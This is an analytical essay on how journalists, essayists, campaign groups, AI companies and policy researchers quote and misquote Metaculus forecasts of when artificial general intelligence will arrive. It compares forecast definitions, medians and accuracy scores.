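The story's caption says that the Metaculus community has brought general AI forward by 25 years since the beginning, which suggests that forecasters changed their minds. But the community also grew from about 20 forecasters to 747, by The Decoder's count, so the starting date of 2050 reflects the views of very few people. In June 2022, Transpolitica counted 497 forecasters and 1,540 predictions, or about three predictions each. Another 250 people joined before the story appeared. Because Metaculus gives the newest forecasts the most weight, newcomers with early dates could have pulled the median down even if earlier forecasters had never reconsidered. The medians alone don't show how much of the shift came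 from newcomers and how much from people changing their minds.

The small starting group also weakens ARK's figure of 80 years, which rests on the forecasts of perhaps a few dozen people.

### Where larger outlets get their dates

In January 2024, the month of ARK's slide, TIME published a long feature on when AGI might arrive. Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, compared three forecasts and did not use Metaculus. The first comes from a model by Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and the second from a survey by the research project AI Impacts. The third comes from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who took part in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The last row of this table adds the Metaculus date that TIME could have printed:

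| Forecast | Event | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's model | AI that could bring a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution | 2033 |
| 1,712 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| 31 superforecasters, June to October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 2070 |
| Metaculus strong question, January 2024 | Someone publicly announces a system that meets the criteria | About the start of 2032 |

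Metaculus's date would have been the earliest of the four, a year or so before that of Epoch's model and 38 years before the superforecasters'. Some of that gap is due to timing, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released. But when their tournament ended in October 2022, the median on Metaculus's strong question was 2040, still thirty years earlier than theirs, and both groups care a lot about accuracy. The groups were also forecasting different events, which may explain some of the remaining gap, since Bostrom could decline to call a system AGI even if it assembled model cars and passed exams. Even so, a reporter who writes that "forecasters expect AGI in 2032" is reporting one group's forecast and ignoring another group's that is decades later.

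Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Henshall that superforecasters have been reasonably accurate on questions up to two years ahead, but that nobody knows whether this extends to questions like AGI. The same doubt applies to Metaculus users, so it is hard to say which group deserves more trust.

Henshall's article shows that a general-interest magazine can report this kind of forecast with its probabilities. Epoch's model gives a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2033. The researchers give 10% by 2027, and the superforecasters give 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. These figures show how unsure each group is, which a single date like January 2026 cannot show. The headline also says that the answer depends on whom you ask.

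Vox wrote about the same tournament in September 2025. Its columnist had found that two people who know AI well could reach contradictory conclusions about its progress, and called the institute's work one of the most promising ways to settle such disagreements. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* also compares superforecasters with AI experts, but on the risk of catastrophe rather than the date of AGI.

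The tournament's design may explain some of its appeal to reporters. Participants had to write down their reasons, and they revised their forecasts over four stages in discussion with others, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The organisers could also reward forecasts on distant questions through reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn more for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This allows forecasts to be scored before the answer is known, but it can reward a shared mistake. Journalists covering the tournament have a set of arguments to draw on and an organiser to interview, whereas a Metaculus page has hundreds of comments but nobody who can speak for the median forecast.

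The Economist's journalists know about Metaculus. In September 2026 the magazine covered AI systems that beat some of the best human forecasters, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) links to that story for results from the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest on the site. Journalists can report who won a contest, but the AGI questions still have no result after more than six years.

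### What Metaculus tells people who quote it

Metaculus counts journalists among its users, and its website footer has a link labelled "For Journalists". Its FAQ is mainly for people who want to forecast, but Metaculus also uses it to clarify several points of wording: the site is neither a prediction market nor an opinion poll, the community prediction is a median, and the resolution criteria determine what a question means.

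Measured against these points, the story in The Decoder describes the forecasters fairly well but the forecasts poorly. It accurately calls Metaculus a "forecasting platform and community". But it calls the strong question a "survey", although Metaculus collects predictions that it can later score, rather than opinions. It also calls the combined figure a "consensus forecast", but the figure is a median, which doesn't require consensus. The median would be January 2026 even if half the crowd expected AGI within months and the other half expected it in the 2050s, as long as the two halves balanced at that date. The story departs furthest from the FAQ where it garbles the criteria for the weak question.

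The story did not call the forecasters experts, but others have, or have come close enough to draw a complaint. *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerned a list that included Metaculus. The list's writers conceded the point and promised to make their article clearer. They kept the forecasts on the list because of the site's track record, and proposed a footnote saying that most of its forecasters are not experts in the subject.

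Metaculus forecasts are easier to report accurately when the question has a yes-or-no answer. The Improve the News Foundation, a news service, collects such claims on a page titled *Metaculus*. One is that there is a 10% risk of China attacking or blockading Taiwan in 2026, a figure credited to "the Metaculus prediction community". The probability is hard to leave out because it is the number on the question page. On the AGI pages that number is a date, and it is easy to overlook that the date marks a 50% probability. Including the probability would have made the headline that ran only three words longer: "Metaculus users see 50% chance of weakly general AI by 2026".

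Metaculus has also offered a way to keep published forecasts current. On 2 June 2023, staff member christian (2023) announced in *christian's Quick takes* that other websites could embed interactive forecasts. The Decoder had used screenshots. An embedded chart updates, but it can then contradict the article around it. By mid-2026, a chart showing June 2028 would have appeared under a headline that gave 2026. A screenshot preserves the forecast the reporter saw, but it needs a dated caption. The captions in The Decoder's story have no dates, so readers today have to work out when "currently" was from the mention of GPT-4.

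## Essays, career advice and campaign material

Writers who want their readers to act on AI quote the Metaculus dates more readily than news reporters do. Some use them to advise people on careers or to rank AI above climate change, and others to call for a halt to AI development. They usually copy the number correctly, but their arguments depend on when AI will be able to replace workers or do its own research, and neither Metaculus question covers that.

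### Two versions of the 80,000 Hours review

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares the forecasts of five groups: the heads of AI companies, published AI researchers, Metaculus users, the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who follow AI closely. He concludes that expert opinion can neither confirm nor rule out AGI before 2030. He argues that this lack of consensus is no excuse for doing nothing, just as it would not be if 30% of experts expected an aeroplane to explode. His argument needs only a substantial chance of early AGI, so the date by which a group gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving supports it better than the group's median date. Todd's summary table includes the 25% date for every group.

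Todd updated the text between 2025 and 2026 but left the caption under his graph alone:

| Part of the page | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text: 25% date | 2027 | 2029 |
| Text: median | 2031 | 2033 |
| Month of those readings | December 2024 | February 2026 |
| Number of forecasts | Over 1,000 | Nearly 2,000 |
| Text: direction of the forecast | Down sharply since 2020 | Down sharply since 2020, but up two years in the last year |
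| Caption: wait for AGI | Down from 50 years to 5 | Down from 50 years to 5 |

The medians in the text match those on the strong question's pages, but rounding exaggerates the rise between them. The median rose fifteen months, from 1 January 2032 to April 2033. It looks like two years because Todd reasonably wrote the first date as "by 2031". Over exactly twelve months the rise was three years, since the median had dipped to April 2030 in February 2025. In the latest list from Metaculus the median is November 2030, so Todd's 2033 is out of date again, this time because the median has fallen.

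The five-year figure was correct in February 2025, but a year later it should have been seven. The 2026 version therefore has "five years" under the graph and 2033 in the text. Its summary table still has the old 25% date of 2027, two years earlier than the one in the text. That row is labelled "January 2025", but the caption is undated. The starting figure of 50 years matches the one ARK Invest printed for the launch of GPT-3, and its origin is just as uncertain.

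The caption also calls the figure a "mean", although Todd correctly writes "median" further down. The mean would be much later. In December 2024, a quarter of the forecast's probability fell before July 2027, a quarter between then and January 2032, a quarter between then and April 2043, and the rest later, including 2.7% after 2199. Even if all the probability in each range fell on the earliest possible date, the mean would be early 2036, more than eleven years away, compared with seven for the median.

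Todd argues that the strong question's definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, but also too lax because it doesn't test whether a system can work on a long task by itself or have a new scientific insight. A reader who accepts both criticisms can't tell whether to move the forecast date earlier or later.

Todd also doubts the forecasters, because Metaculus users seem to be unusually interested in AI and a record on near-term politics and economics may not carry over to something this new. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* wrote that nobody has shown that crowd forecasts are valid over such long periods, least of all for an event that has never happened. The commenter added that consulting them is not far from consulting a fortune-teller.

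The post asked whether the charity's career advice still held up given these dates. But its writer was puzzled that the strong median, then 2038, was eleven years later than the weak one, even though Metaculus users expected superintelligence only about ten months after AGI. The strong question's model car requirement may explain some of the gap, since forecasters could expect software to improve much faster than robots.

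### The definition the superforecasters used

Todd writes that the superforecasters used "the same definition as Metaculus", and his table says the same of Samotsvety. Neither is correct, according to the wording in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which the Forecasting Research Institute co-wrote:

| | Metaculus, weak | Metaculus, strong | Superforecasters, 2022 | Samotsvety, 2023 |
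|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Text only, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Two hours, with judges trying to unmask the machine | Two hours, with judges trying to unmask the machine | Judges try to tell it from a person in the top 5%, who can consult experts |
| Knowledge | Winograd schemas | 90% on exam-style questions | High competency across diverse fields | – |
| Mathematics or programming | SAT mathematics | 90% on interview-level problems | High competency on interview-level problems | – |
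| Video game | *Montezuma's Revenge* | – | *Montezuma's Revenge* | – |
| Robotics | – | Model car | – | – |
| What counts as arrival | Public announcement | Public announcement | Publicly known | Development |

The institute ranks its criteria as harder than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's. Three of its tests resemble the strong question's, but the video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, comes from the weak question, so a system could meet the strong criteria and still fail the institute's. The ranking is still sensible, because few people would think a video game harder than assembling a model car with a robot.

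Todd's mistake makes the Metaculus forecasters and the superforecasters look closer than they were. When the tournament ended in October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. That was twenty years later than the strong median, for what was probably an easier test. If the institute had included the model car task, the superforecasters' date would presumably have been even later.

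Todd gives their 25% date as 2048 in his text and 2047 in his table. The institute's post includes only the 5%, 50% and 95% dates. A straight line from 5% in 2035 to 50% in 2060 reaches 25% in 2046, so either of Todd's figures is plausible.

The same tournament supports his complaint that such tests are too easy. Afterwards the institute asked participants about AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters who answered gave a median 13% chance of this happening by 2070. As a group, they had earlier given AI an even chance of passing the list of tests by 2060. They evidently thought a machine could pass every test and still be far from replacing workers.

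The 13% figure is not very reliable, though, because the survey offered no reward for accuracy and the answers were inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

### AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks"

In *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), the researcher John Halstead argues that people who want to do the most good should usually work on AI, engineered viruses or nuclear war before climate change. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe from climate change is around 1 in 100,000. He thinks the other three risks are much larger and that far fewer people work on them.

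Halstead cites three forecasts to show that the danger from AI is not speculative. One is Cotra's date of 2040, and another is a 2017 survey of AI researchers that implied about a 4% chance of AI causing human extinction this century. The third is from Metaculus, whose forecasters, he writes, think AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" will be created in 2042.

Halstead was probably looking at the strong question, whose median fell from 2058 in March 2022 to 2040 in July, passing 2042 on the way. He may instead have used the weak question, whose median was October 2042 that spring. Neither question requires AI to beat humans at all relevant tasks. The forecasts were also for a public announcement, but Halstead described them as forecasts of when the AI would be created. He presented the median, the date by which forecasters saw an even chance of the announcement, as what they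 "think" will happen.

A commenter asked Halstead how he had got that sentence from the question's criteria. Halstead answered that he had thought this was what AGI meant. He agreed that the criteria didn't state it, but said he had taken it as implied, and asked whether he should change the report. The commenter replied that it depends on whether forecasters answer the written criteria or the question's "vibe". The commenter expected the criteria to matter quite a bit and wanted a more nuanced sentence, adding that anyone who thinks the criteria and the everyday idea of AGI are nearly the same needs a separate argument for that.

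Metaculus scores forecasts against the criteria, which supports the commenter. But nobody can be scored on this question until it resolves, so some users may well be forecasting the everyday idea of AGI. The dates for the two could differ by almost two decades. The median date was about 2060 in the Grace survey from the same summer, which did ask about machines doing every task better than people.

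That correction would not change Halstead's ranking, which depends mainly on how likely each catastrophe is and how few people work on preventing it. AI that arrives around 2060 would still come within many readers' lifetimes. The date made the danger vivid, and in the next paragraph Halstead writes that he thinks it highly likely his daughter will live through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or transformative AI.

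### "Perhaps this is the fire alarm?"

On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out, Chris_Leong posted the Metaculus dates for AGI on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The forecasts put weak AGI a little over two years away and AGI as defined in the strong question about ten years away. Leong warned that Metaculus could be wrong, advised readers to consult other sources, and pointed out that the dates were for when a system would become publicly known, not when it would first exist. Leong then asked whether this was the fire alarm for AGI.

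The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. People in a room filling with smoke often stay put because they don't want to look panicky, and a fire alarm lets them leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no such alarm.

On LessWrong, commenters on Chris_Leong's post disagreed about whether an alarm has to make people act. One objected that most governments had never heard of Metaculus and might pay more attention to a YouGov poll in which 46% of US adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Someone replied that an alarm keeps buzzing even if everyone in the room is deaf. Another commenter pointed out that the analogy is about the alarm's effect on people. In that sense, a forecast that few outsiders read was a poor candidate. On the other forum, Greg_Colbourn thought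 the alarm had first gone off inside DeepMind in 2017 or OpenAI in 2020.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued more about the forecast itself. A user called titotal predicted instead that there would be no AGI within ten years, that an AI bubble would burst when people discovered the limits of deep learning, and that AGI was at least decades away. The first part differs from the crowd's forecast only in confidence, since the crowd gave it an even chance. In November 2025 another user wrote that the prediction still looked good, but its ten years don't end until March 2033.

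Guy Raveh downvoted the post, on the grounds that Metaculus forecasts about AGI are no more reliable than chance. Gabriel Mukobi replied that they are rough averages of what informed people think, and that it is useful to see how they change. Vasco Grilo then produced the site's record. A Brier score is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. These were the community prediction's average scores, with the number of questions in brackets:

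| Time before the question resolved | All subjects | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| One month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| Six months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| One year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| Three years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| Five years | 0.278 (8) | – |

A year ahead, Metaculus's community prediction did slightly worse on AI questions than answering 50% to everything. This is the best evidence anyone in the thread offered for Raveh's view, but it comes from only thirteen questions. The Brier scores also cover yes-or-no questions, and the crowd could be better or worse at predicting dates. A separate Metaculus forecast had a Brier score of 0.107 on the same thirteen questions (lower is better), but the AGI dates that people quote come from the community prediction.

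Half a year earlier, Max Anton Brewer had used a much more flattering number. *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), Brewer's essay in the autumn 2022 issue of the magazine Return, praises Metaculus for an average Brier score of 0.105. That is close to Grilo's figures for all subjects and about half the best score for AI questions. The Blaze, a conservative news site, also carries the essay under Brewer's name, with the title *When will computers be smarter than humans?*

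Brewer correctly reported the median on Metaculus's weak AGI question as 2028 and described the system in that question as digital-only, but then said AGI would arrive by 2025. Brewer reached that date by "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting", which is essentially the extrapolation Gabe M later tried under Leong's post. Brewer admitted that it is foolish to expect a trend to continue in a straight line, but argued that AI progress showed no sign of slowing. The weak AGI question was still open at the end of 2025.

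Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had just reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich_Grunewald replied by quoting the question's criteria, which showed that users were forecasting when an AI would pass four specific tests, whatever the question's title said. David Mathers added that the tests matter little in themselves. He said people care about AI that can automate labour or scientific research, and the questions rest on the assumption that passing the tests correlates with that ability.

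### Campaigners who want AI development to stop

Anthony Aguirre helped launch Metaculus and is now executive director of the Future of Life Institute. He told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the institute takes up nearly all his time and that Metaculus is among his other roles. A month later, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) called on governments to prevent the development of AGI through legal limits on computing power and strict liability for developers. As part of his evidence that AGI is close, he writes that expert predictors with proven track records give it a 25% chance within 1–2 years and "50% for 2-5 years".

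Aguirre's numbers come from the two Metaculus questions and are about right. In early March 2025 the weak median was roughly two years away and the strong median five. The range "2–5 years" therefore spans the median forecasts for two different events, though readers will naturally take it as uncertainty about when one event will happen. The strong median was also unusually low that month. With its December 2024 or August 2025 value, Aguirre would have written "2–7 years".

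Aguirre's caveat "by some definition" is necessary because his essay defines the same labels differently from Metaculus, so the Metaculus dates are not forecasts of AGI as he defines it. In his table of terms, "weak" AGI performs tasks at an average human level, and his examples are OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which were already on sale while Metaculus's weak question was still open. His "full" AGI can do roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level, which is far more than passing the four tests in Metaculus's strong question.

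"Expert predictors" is also a generous description of Metaculus users, since anyone can join the site and nobody has a track record on AGI. Aguirre knows how Metaculus works and may have meant that its users are experts at predicting, but readers are likely to think of experts on AI.

*Timelines to AGI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, quotes the forecast more accurately. It reports a 50% chance of weak AGI being publicly known by 2027, which includes the probability, the word "weak" and the requirement that it be publicly known. The page leaves out the strong question, whose median has been 2030 or later in every reading. It lists the Metaculus date beside ranges from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both of which begin in 2028.

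PauseAI then advises people to act as if AGI could be developed in the next few months. None of the three forecasts makes that likely, and PauseAI does not claim that they do. The group admits on the page that past predictions about AI were too optimistic, but argues that when the danger is extinction, even a small chance of a very early date is reason enough to prepare. A search found no page by ControlAI, another campaign group, that quotes either median.

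Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the falling forecast on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. ARK extrapolated a similar fall, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can know the date and that the world must therefore act without knowing it.

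Their series stops in 2023, although the page mentions events of July 2025. In October 2025 the strong median was again 2033. Adding that reading would have weakened the claim that fast progress surprises forecasters "again and again", since the date showed no net change in more than two years. The conclusion would still hold, because a forecast that moves sixteen years in two years and then varies between 2030 and 2033 is a poor basis for waiting.

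The page refers readers to 80,000 Hours for more examples, but there the same forecast starts in 2020 at 50 years away, or about 2070. Both histories can be right only if the strong median fell by about 20 years within months of the question opening. The 2049 figure fits better with the drift towards later dates that gwern saw during 2021.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, compared superintelligence to an incoming asteroid in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He took his date for AGI from Hinton, who thought it might be 20 years away or less, rather than from either median. He cited "a reputable prediction market" for the claim that superintelligence would probably follow within a year, but linked to a question on Metaculus, which is not a prediction market.

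That question measures the time from AGI to superintelligence. A similar question starts at weak AGI, and its forecast was 42.6 months a few weeks earlier. Tegmark chose the appropriate question, because he had defined AGI as AI that can do most intellectual tasks, including developing AI. He argued that superintelligence is a shorter-term problem than climate change, so he needed both the time until AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence.

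### Whether to campaign on a 10% date

In *AI Risk timelines*, Greg Colbourn (2026) argues that campaigners quote the wrong number. He says people trying to prevent a catastrophe should treat the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as their deadline, and he puts that year at 2026. He adapts an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, nobody would plan around the year by which the chance reached 50%.

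Colbourn got the 10% from a page that combines several forecasts and gives an 80% range. Such a range leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date than its lower end, which was 2027. He could have used a higher figure from the weak question alone, because in mid-2026 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 11 November 2026. On the strong question, they gave a 25% chance by March 2029.

The principle is sound, since a deadline for preventing extinction should come well before the date by which AGI is as likely as not. But a weak definition distorts the early end of a forecast most. If a system could pass the tests while being good at little else, building one is probably among the quickest ways to pass them, and such systems will account for much of the early probability.

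A commenter called fergusq pressed this objection, writing that the tests are harmless in themselves and that nothing in either Metaculus question implies that a system able to pass them would be dangerous. Colbourn acknowledged leaving out a step and added to the post that AGI would automate AI research and quickly improve itself into superintelligence. He also thought that a single system able to do such different things would have to be general.

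fergusq then described a way round this. A company could take an existing language model such as GPT-5 and train it further on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one network with no separate parts, able to comment on its own play, so it would count as a unified system. It might be no better at anything else. Colbourn accepted the point but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this, although it looked possible already.

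That shortcut is harder to use on the Turing test, because a judge can ask about anything. fergusq objected that the result depends heavily on who the judges are and how well they know the system. Another forum user had noticed that a judge can identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something that its maker's terms of service forbid but a person might happily supply, which makes the test harder than its designers probably intended.

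Colbourn wrote that the most relevant test for the danger he had in mind would be whether AI can do research as well as the top staff of AI companies. But he feared that by the time anyone could settle that question, it would be too late to stop. fergusq replied that if Colbourn cares about automated AI research, he should look for a forecast of that, or of a good indicator of it. The weak tests do have one advantage, which is that a system might pass them while there is still time to act. In that case, though, the date is a warning sign, and Colbourn treats it as a deadline.

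Other readers rejected the number itself. Marcus Abramovitch put the chance of AGI in 2026 below 10%, and Colbourn answered that this was at odds with an aggregate of informed forecasts. One commenter put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 below 1 in 10,000. Quoting Metaculus won't persuade a reader who holds that view, because the dispute is over whether its forecasters know anything about the subject.

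*Enough about AI timelines*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges campaigners to stop relying on dates. It argues that a pause is worth demanding whether AGI is two years away or twenty, and that anyone who changes strategy each time a new model appears has planned too narrowly. It recommends talking less about timelines and calling elected representatives instead. One commenter agreed in part, complaining that people plan too much around a median year and too little around the whole range of dates.

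## AI company papers, policy research and government documents

Research papers and official reports usually have references, so readers can check which Metaculus question a figure came from. Among four such documents, a Google DeepMind paper quotes a question about a Turing test, a RAND report describes the fall in the strong question's median, a cybersecurity paper gives that median with a date, and a British government annex cites the weak question without a figure. None of their conclusions depends on Metaculus, but the DeepMind paper and the annex both make its forecasts look like better evidence of early AGI than they are.

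### A Turing test in Google DeepMind's safety plan

In April 2025, researchers at Google's AI laboratory published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for preventing AGI from severely harming humanity (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). They are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible. They therefore focus on safety measures that a company could quickly add to the way it already builds AI, and leave out more basic research that might take many years to produce results.

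They quote Metaculus as evidence that such an early date is plausible. The forecast they use is for whether a machine will pass a particular Turing test by 2029, not for either of Metaculus's AGI questions. The community prediction rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in late October 2024.

The test is named after a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that a machine would pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doubted it. According to Shah and colleagues, the test involves three judges, three human volunteers and one AI system. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, 24 hours in total. The machine passes if at least two judges believe it is human.

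The rise from 26% to 80% is even larger than it looks, because a forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time runs out. If forecasters in May 2020 had thought a pass equally likely in each remaining year and then learned nothing new, their 26% would have fallen to about 15% by October 2024, with almost half the time gone. Forecasters evidently saw strong signs of progress in those years, at least in machines that can hold a conversation.

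How much this says about AGI is another matter. Metaculus's own AGI questions had medians and ranges at about the same time, and these show roughly what chance the crowd gave each event by the end of 2029:

| Metaculus question | Date of reading | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test | Late October 2024 | 80% |
| Weak question | Around the turn of 2025 | A little over 75% |
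| Strong question | December 2024 | About 39% |

The last figure is a linear interpolation between the strong question's 25% date, July 2027, and its median, January 2032. The true value must be between 25% and 50%. A value well below 80% makes sense because the strong question combines a two-hour Turing test with three other tests.

The AI that worries Shah and colleagues is even further from the Turing test. They use the term "Exceptional AGI" for a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To pass a Turing test, a machine only has to seem like an ordinary person, and it must hide whatever it does better than people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly. It could converse convincingly for two hours and still be unable to manage a month-long engineering project. Because the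 judges can ask about anything, a pass would be some evidence of broad ability, but not of ability at the level of top professionals.

### Why the paper needed only a plausible date

Shah and colleagues explain what the test involves and warn that forecasts define advanced AI in different ways. They first cite the Metaculus number when discussing predictions based on the growth of computing power, including Kurzweil's, and sensibly use it to check whether his date is still believable.

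A few paragraphs later, they sum up the forecasts and call the same 80% perhaps the best example of support for short timelines. By "short timelines" they mean Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade, which the Metaculus question does not ask about. Their summary also describes the crowd as expecting a pass "in 2029", but 2029 is the deadline, and a pass in 2026 would also count.

The other recent forecasts they list concern more powerful AI, and are much less favourable to 2030:

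| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | A machine passes the Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test | 80% by 2029 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | AI has an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution | 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | The same, in a model that builds on Cotra's | 50% by 2043 |
| Tom Davidson, 2021 | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 |
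| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |

Without the Turing test, the highest probability for 2030 in this list is Cotra's 15%. That would still be enough to support the paper's aim of having safety measures ready at short notice. The strong question's figure of roughly 39% would have supported the case better than the 80%, because it comes from a test of several abilities at once. The test's model car task is a poor fit for Exceptional AGI, which excludes physical tasks, but removing it could only have raised the probability.

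Shah and colleagues also give reasons to distrust every date in the list. They cite a study of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts. Many of the predictions put advanced AI 15 to 25 years ahead. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. Shah and colleagues conclude that nobody should bet heavily on one particular future, which is consistent with planning for an early date without predicting it.

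### RAND's three versions of one fall

The most detailed policy document to quote the AGI medians is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy. It compares surveys, crowd forecasts, models of computing power and trends in what AI systems can do. RAND initiated the work and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so it is not an official document, although the first three of its eight recommendations are mainly for US government policymakers.

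The report describes the fall in the Metaculus forecast three times, each time differently:

| Place in the report | The fall it describes | Source it cites | Comparison with the Metaculus record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote to the summary | 50 years to five, for tests like those of the weak and strong questions | None for this figure | The strong median was five years away in February 2025; the weak median was only about 30 years away in early 2020 |
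| Chapter on methods | About 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 | Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours, dated March 2025 | The strong median was April 2033 in late February 2026; the 2070 is uncertain |
| Appendix | 50 years in 2020 to under ten by 2025 | The strong question and Todd | Under ten years is correct for every reading in 2025 |

The appendix has the safest version, because it links to the right question and its "under ten years" is loose enough to have stayed true while the median moved between 2030 and 2033. The footnote is the least accurate, because it applies a fall in the strong question's median to both questions and uses a five-year wait that was out of date within months. The wait had grown to more than seven and a half years by late October 2025.

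The chapter's figure of 2033 is correct, but it could not have come from the version of Todd's review that Sarma and colleagues cite. In March 2025 the review gave the median as 2031, and Todd changed it to 2033 only in 2026. The RAND researchers may have read the updated page and kept the original date in their reference, or they may have taken the figure directly from Metaculus, since they list the strong question's page with a date of 2 March 2026.

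RAND's starting date of 2070 has a weaker basis. It probably comes from adding the rounded 50 years in Todd's graph caption to 2020. Anyone who cites RAND for the date will seem to have an authoritative source, but the citation chain leads back to the same unexplained 50 years.

Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's prose under their direction, and that the drafts sometimes had wrong publication years or cited the wrong version of a paper. Each researcher then checked every reference. They were looking for errors like the mismatch between a 2025 source and a 2026 figure, though a person could easily have made that one too, by updating the number and forgetting the citation.

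### What RAND's warning about a "lower bar" covers

Both the chapter and the appendix warn that Metaculus's criteria "set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI". RAND's own definition sets a higher bar, requiring AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues explain that such a gap is hard to avoid because a forecasting site needs conditions that someone can check, which makes the target narrower than the general idea of AGI. Narrower targets are usually easier to hit, so the forecast dates will tend to be earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions.

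This explains most of the tests well, but not the model car test, which RAND's definition does not require. The "lower bar" therefore fits the weak question better than the strong one, which is the source of the chapter's dates.

The summary also leaves out the warning that the crowd's criteria are comparatively easy to meet, though policymakers are most likely to need it there. It says that central estimates from prediction markets and models of computing power now fall in the 2030s, and that different definitions of AGI explain part of the disagreement between forecasters.

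RAND's description of prediction markets does not fit Metaculus very well. Sarma and colleagues worry that a question lasting decades ties up bettors' money, and that rich traders could manipulate a market with few participants. Neither problem applies to Metaculus, because its users stake no money. The concern that technologists may be overrepresented among participants does apply.

### Whether the change of direction is strong evidence

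RAND advises readers to treat specific years as tentative and pay more attention to the direction in which forecasts have moved. Its table of signals rates the shift towards earlier dates as high in robustness and particular dates as low. Sarma and colleagues reason that surveys, crowd forecasts and models of computing power use independent methods and have all moved the same way.

The methods are less independent than this suggests. Metaculus users can read the surveys and the models before forecasting, and many probably do. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Their introduction also cites both the 2023 survey of AI researchers and Todd's review as evidence that expectations have shifted, although the survey is one of the forecasts Todd reviews.

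They find further agreement in what they call an independent European assessment, which concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Their reference shows that RAND published it, and by their own account it reviewed the same evidence. It therefore adds no new observations, though it may well be careful work by different researchers.

The direction of change also depends on the period. The strong median fell a long way between 2020 and early 2026, but it rose by three years between February 2025 and February 2026. Sarma and colleagues mention that at the end of 2025 some well-known individuals moved their dates later, and argue that this does not reverse the longer trend. They leave out the Metaculus rise, which does not reverse the longer trend either. A policymaker who reads only that the forecast went from 2070 to 2033 would probably think it was still falling.

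One experiment in the report gives a better reason to take the Metaculus crowd seriously. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI systems would score on standard tests, including one of competition mathematics. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt made the best-calibrated forecasts. AI experts underestimated the progress, and superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated it the most.

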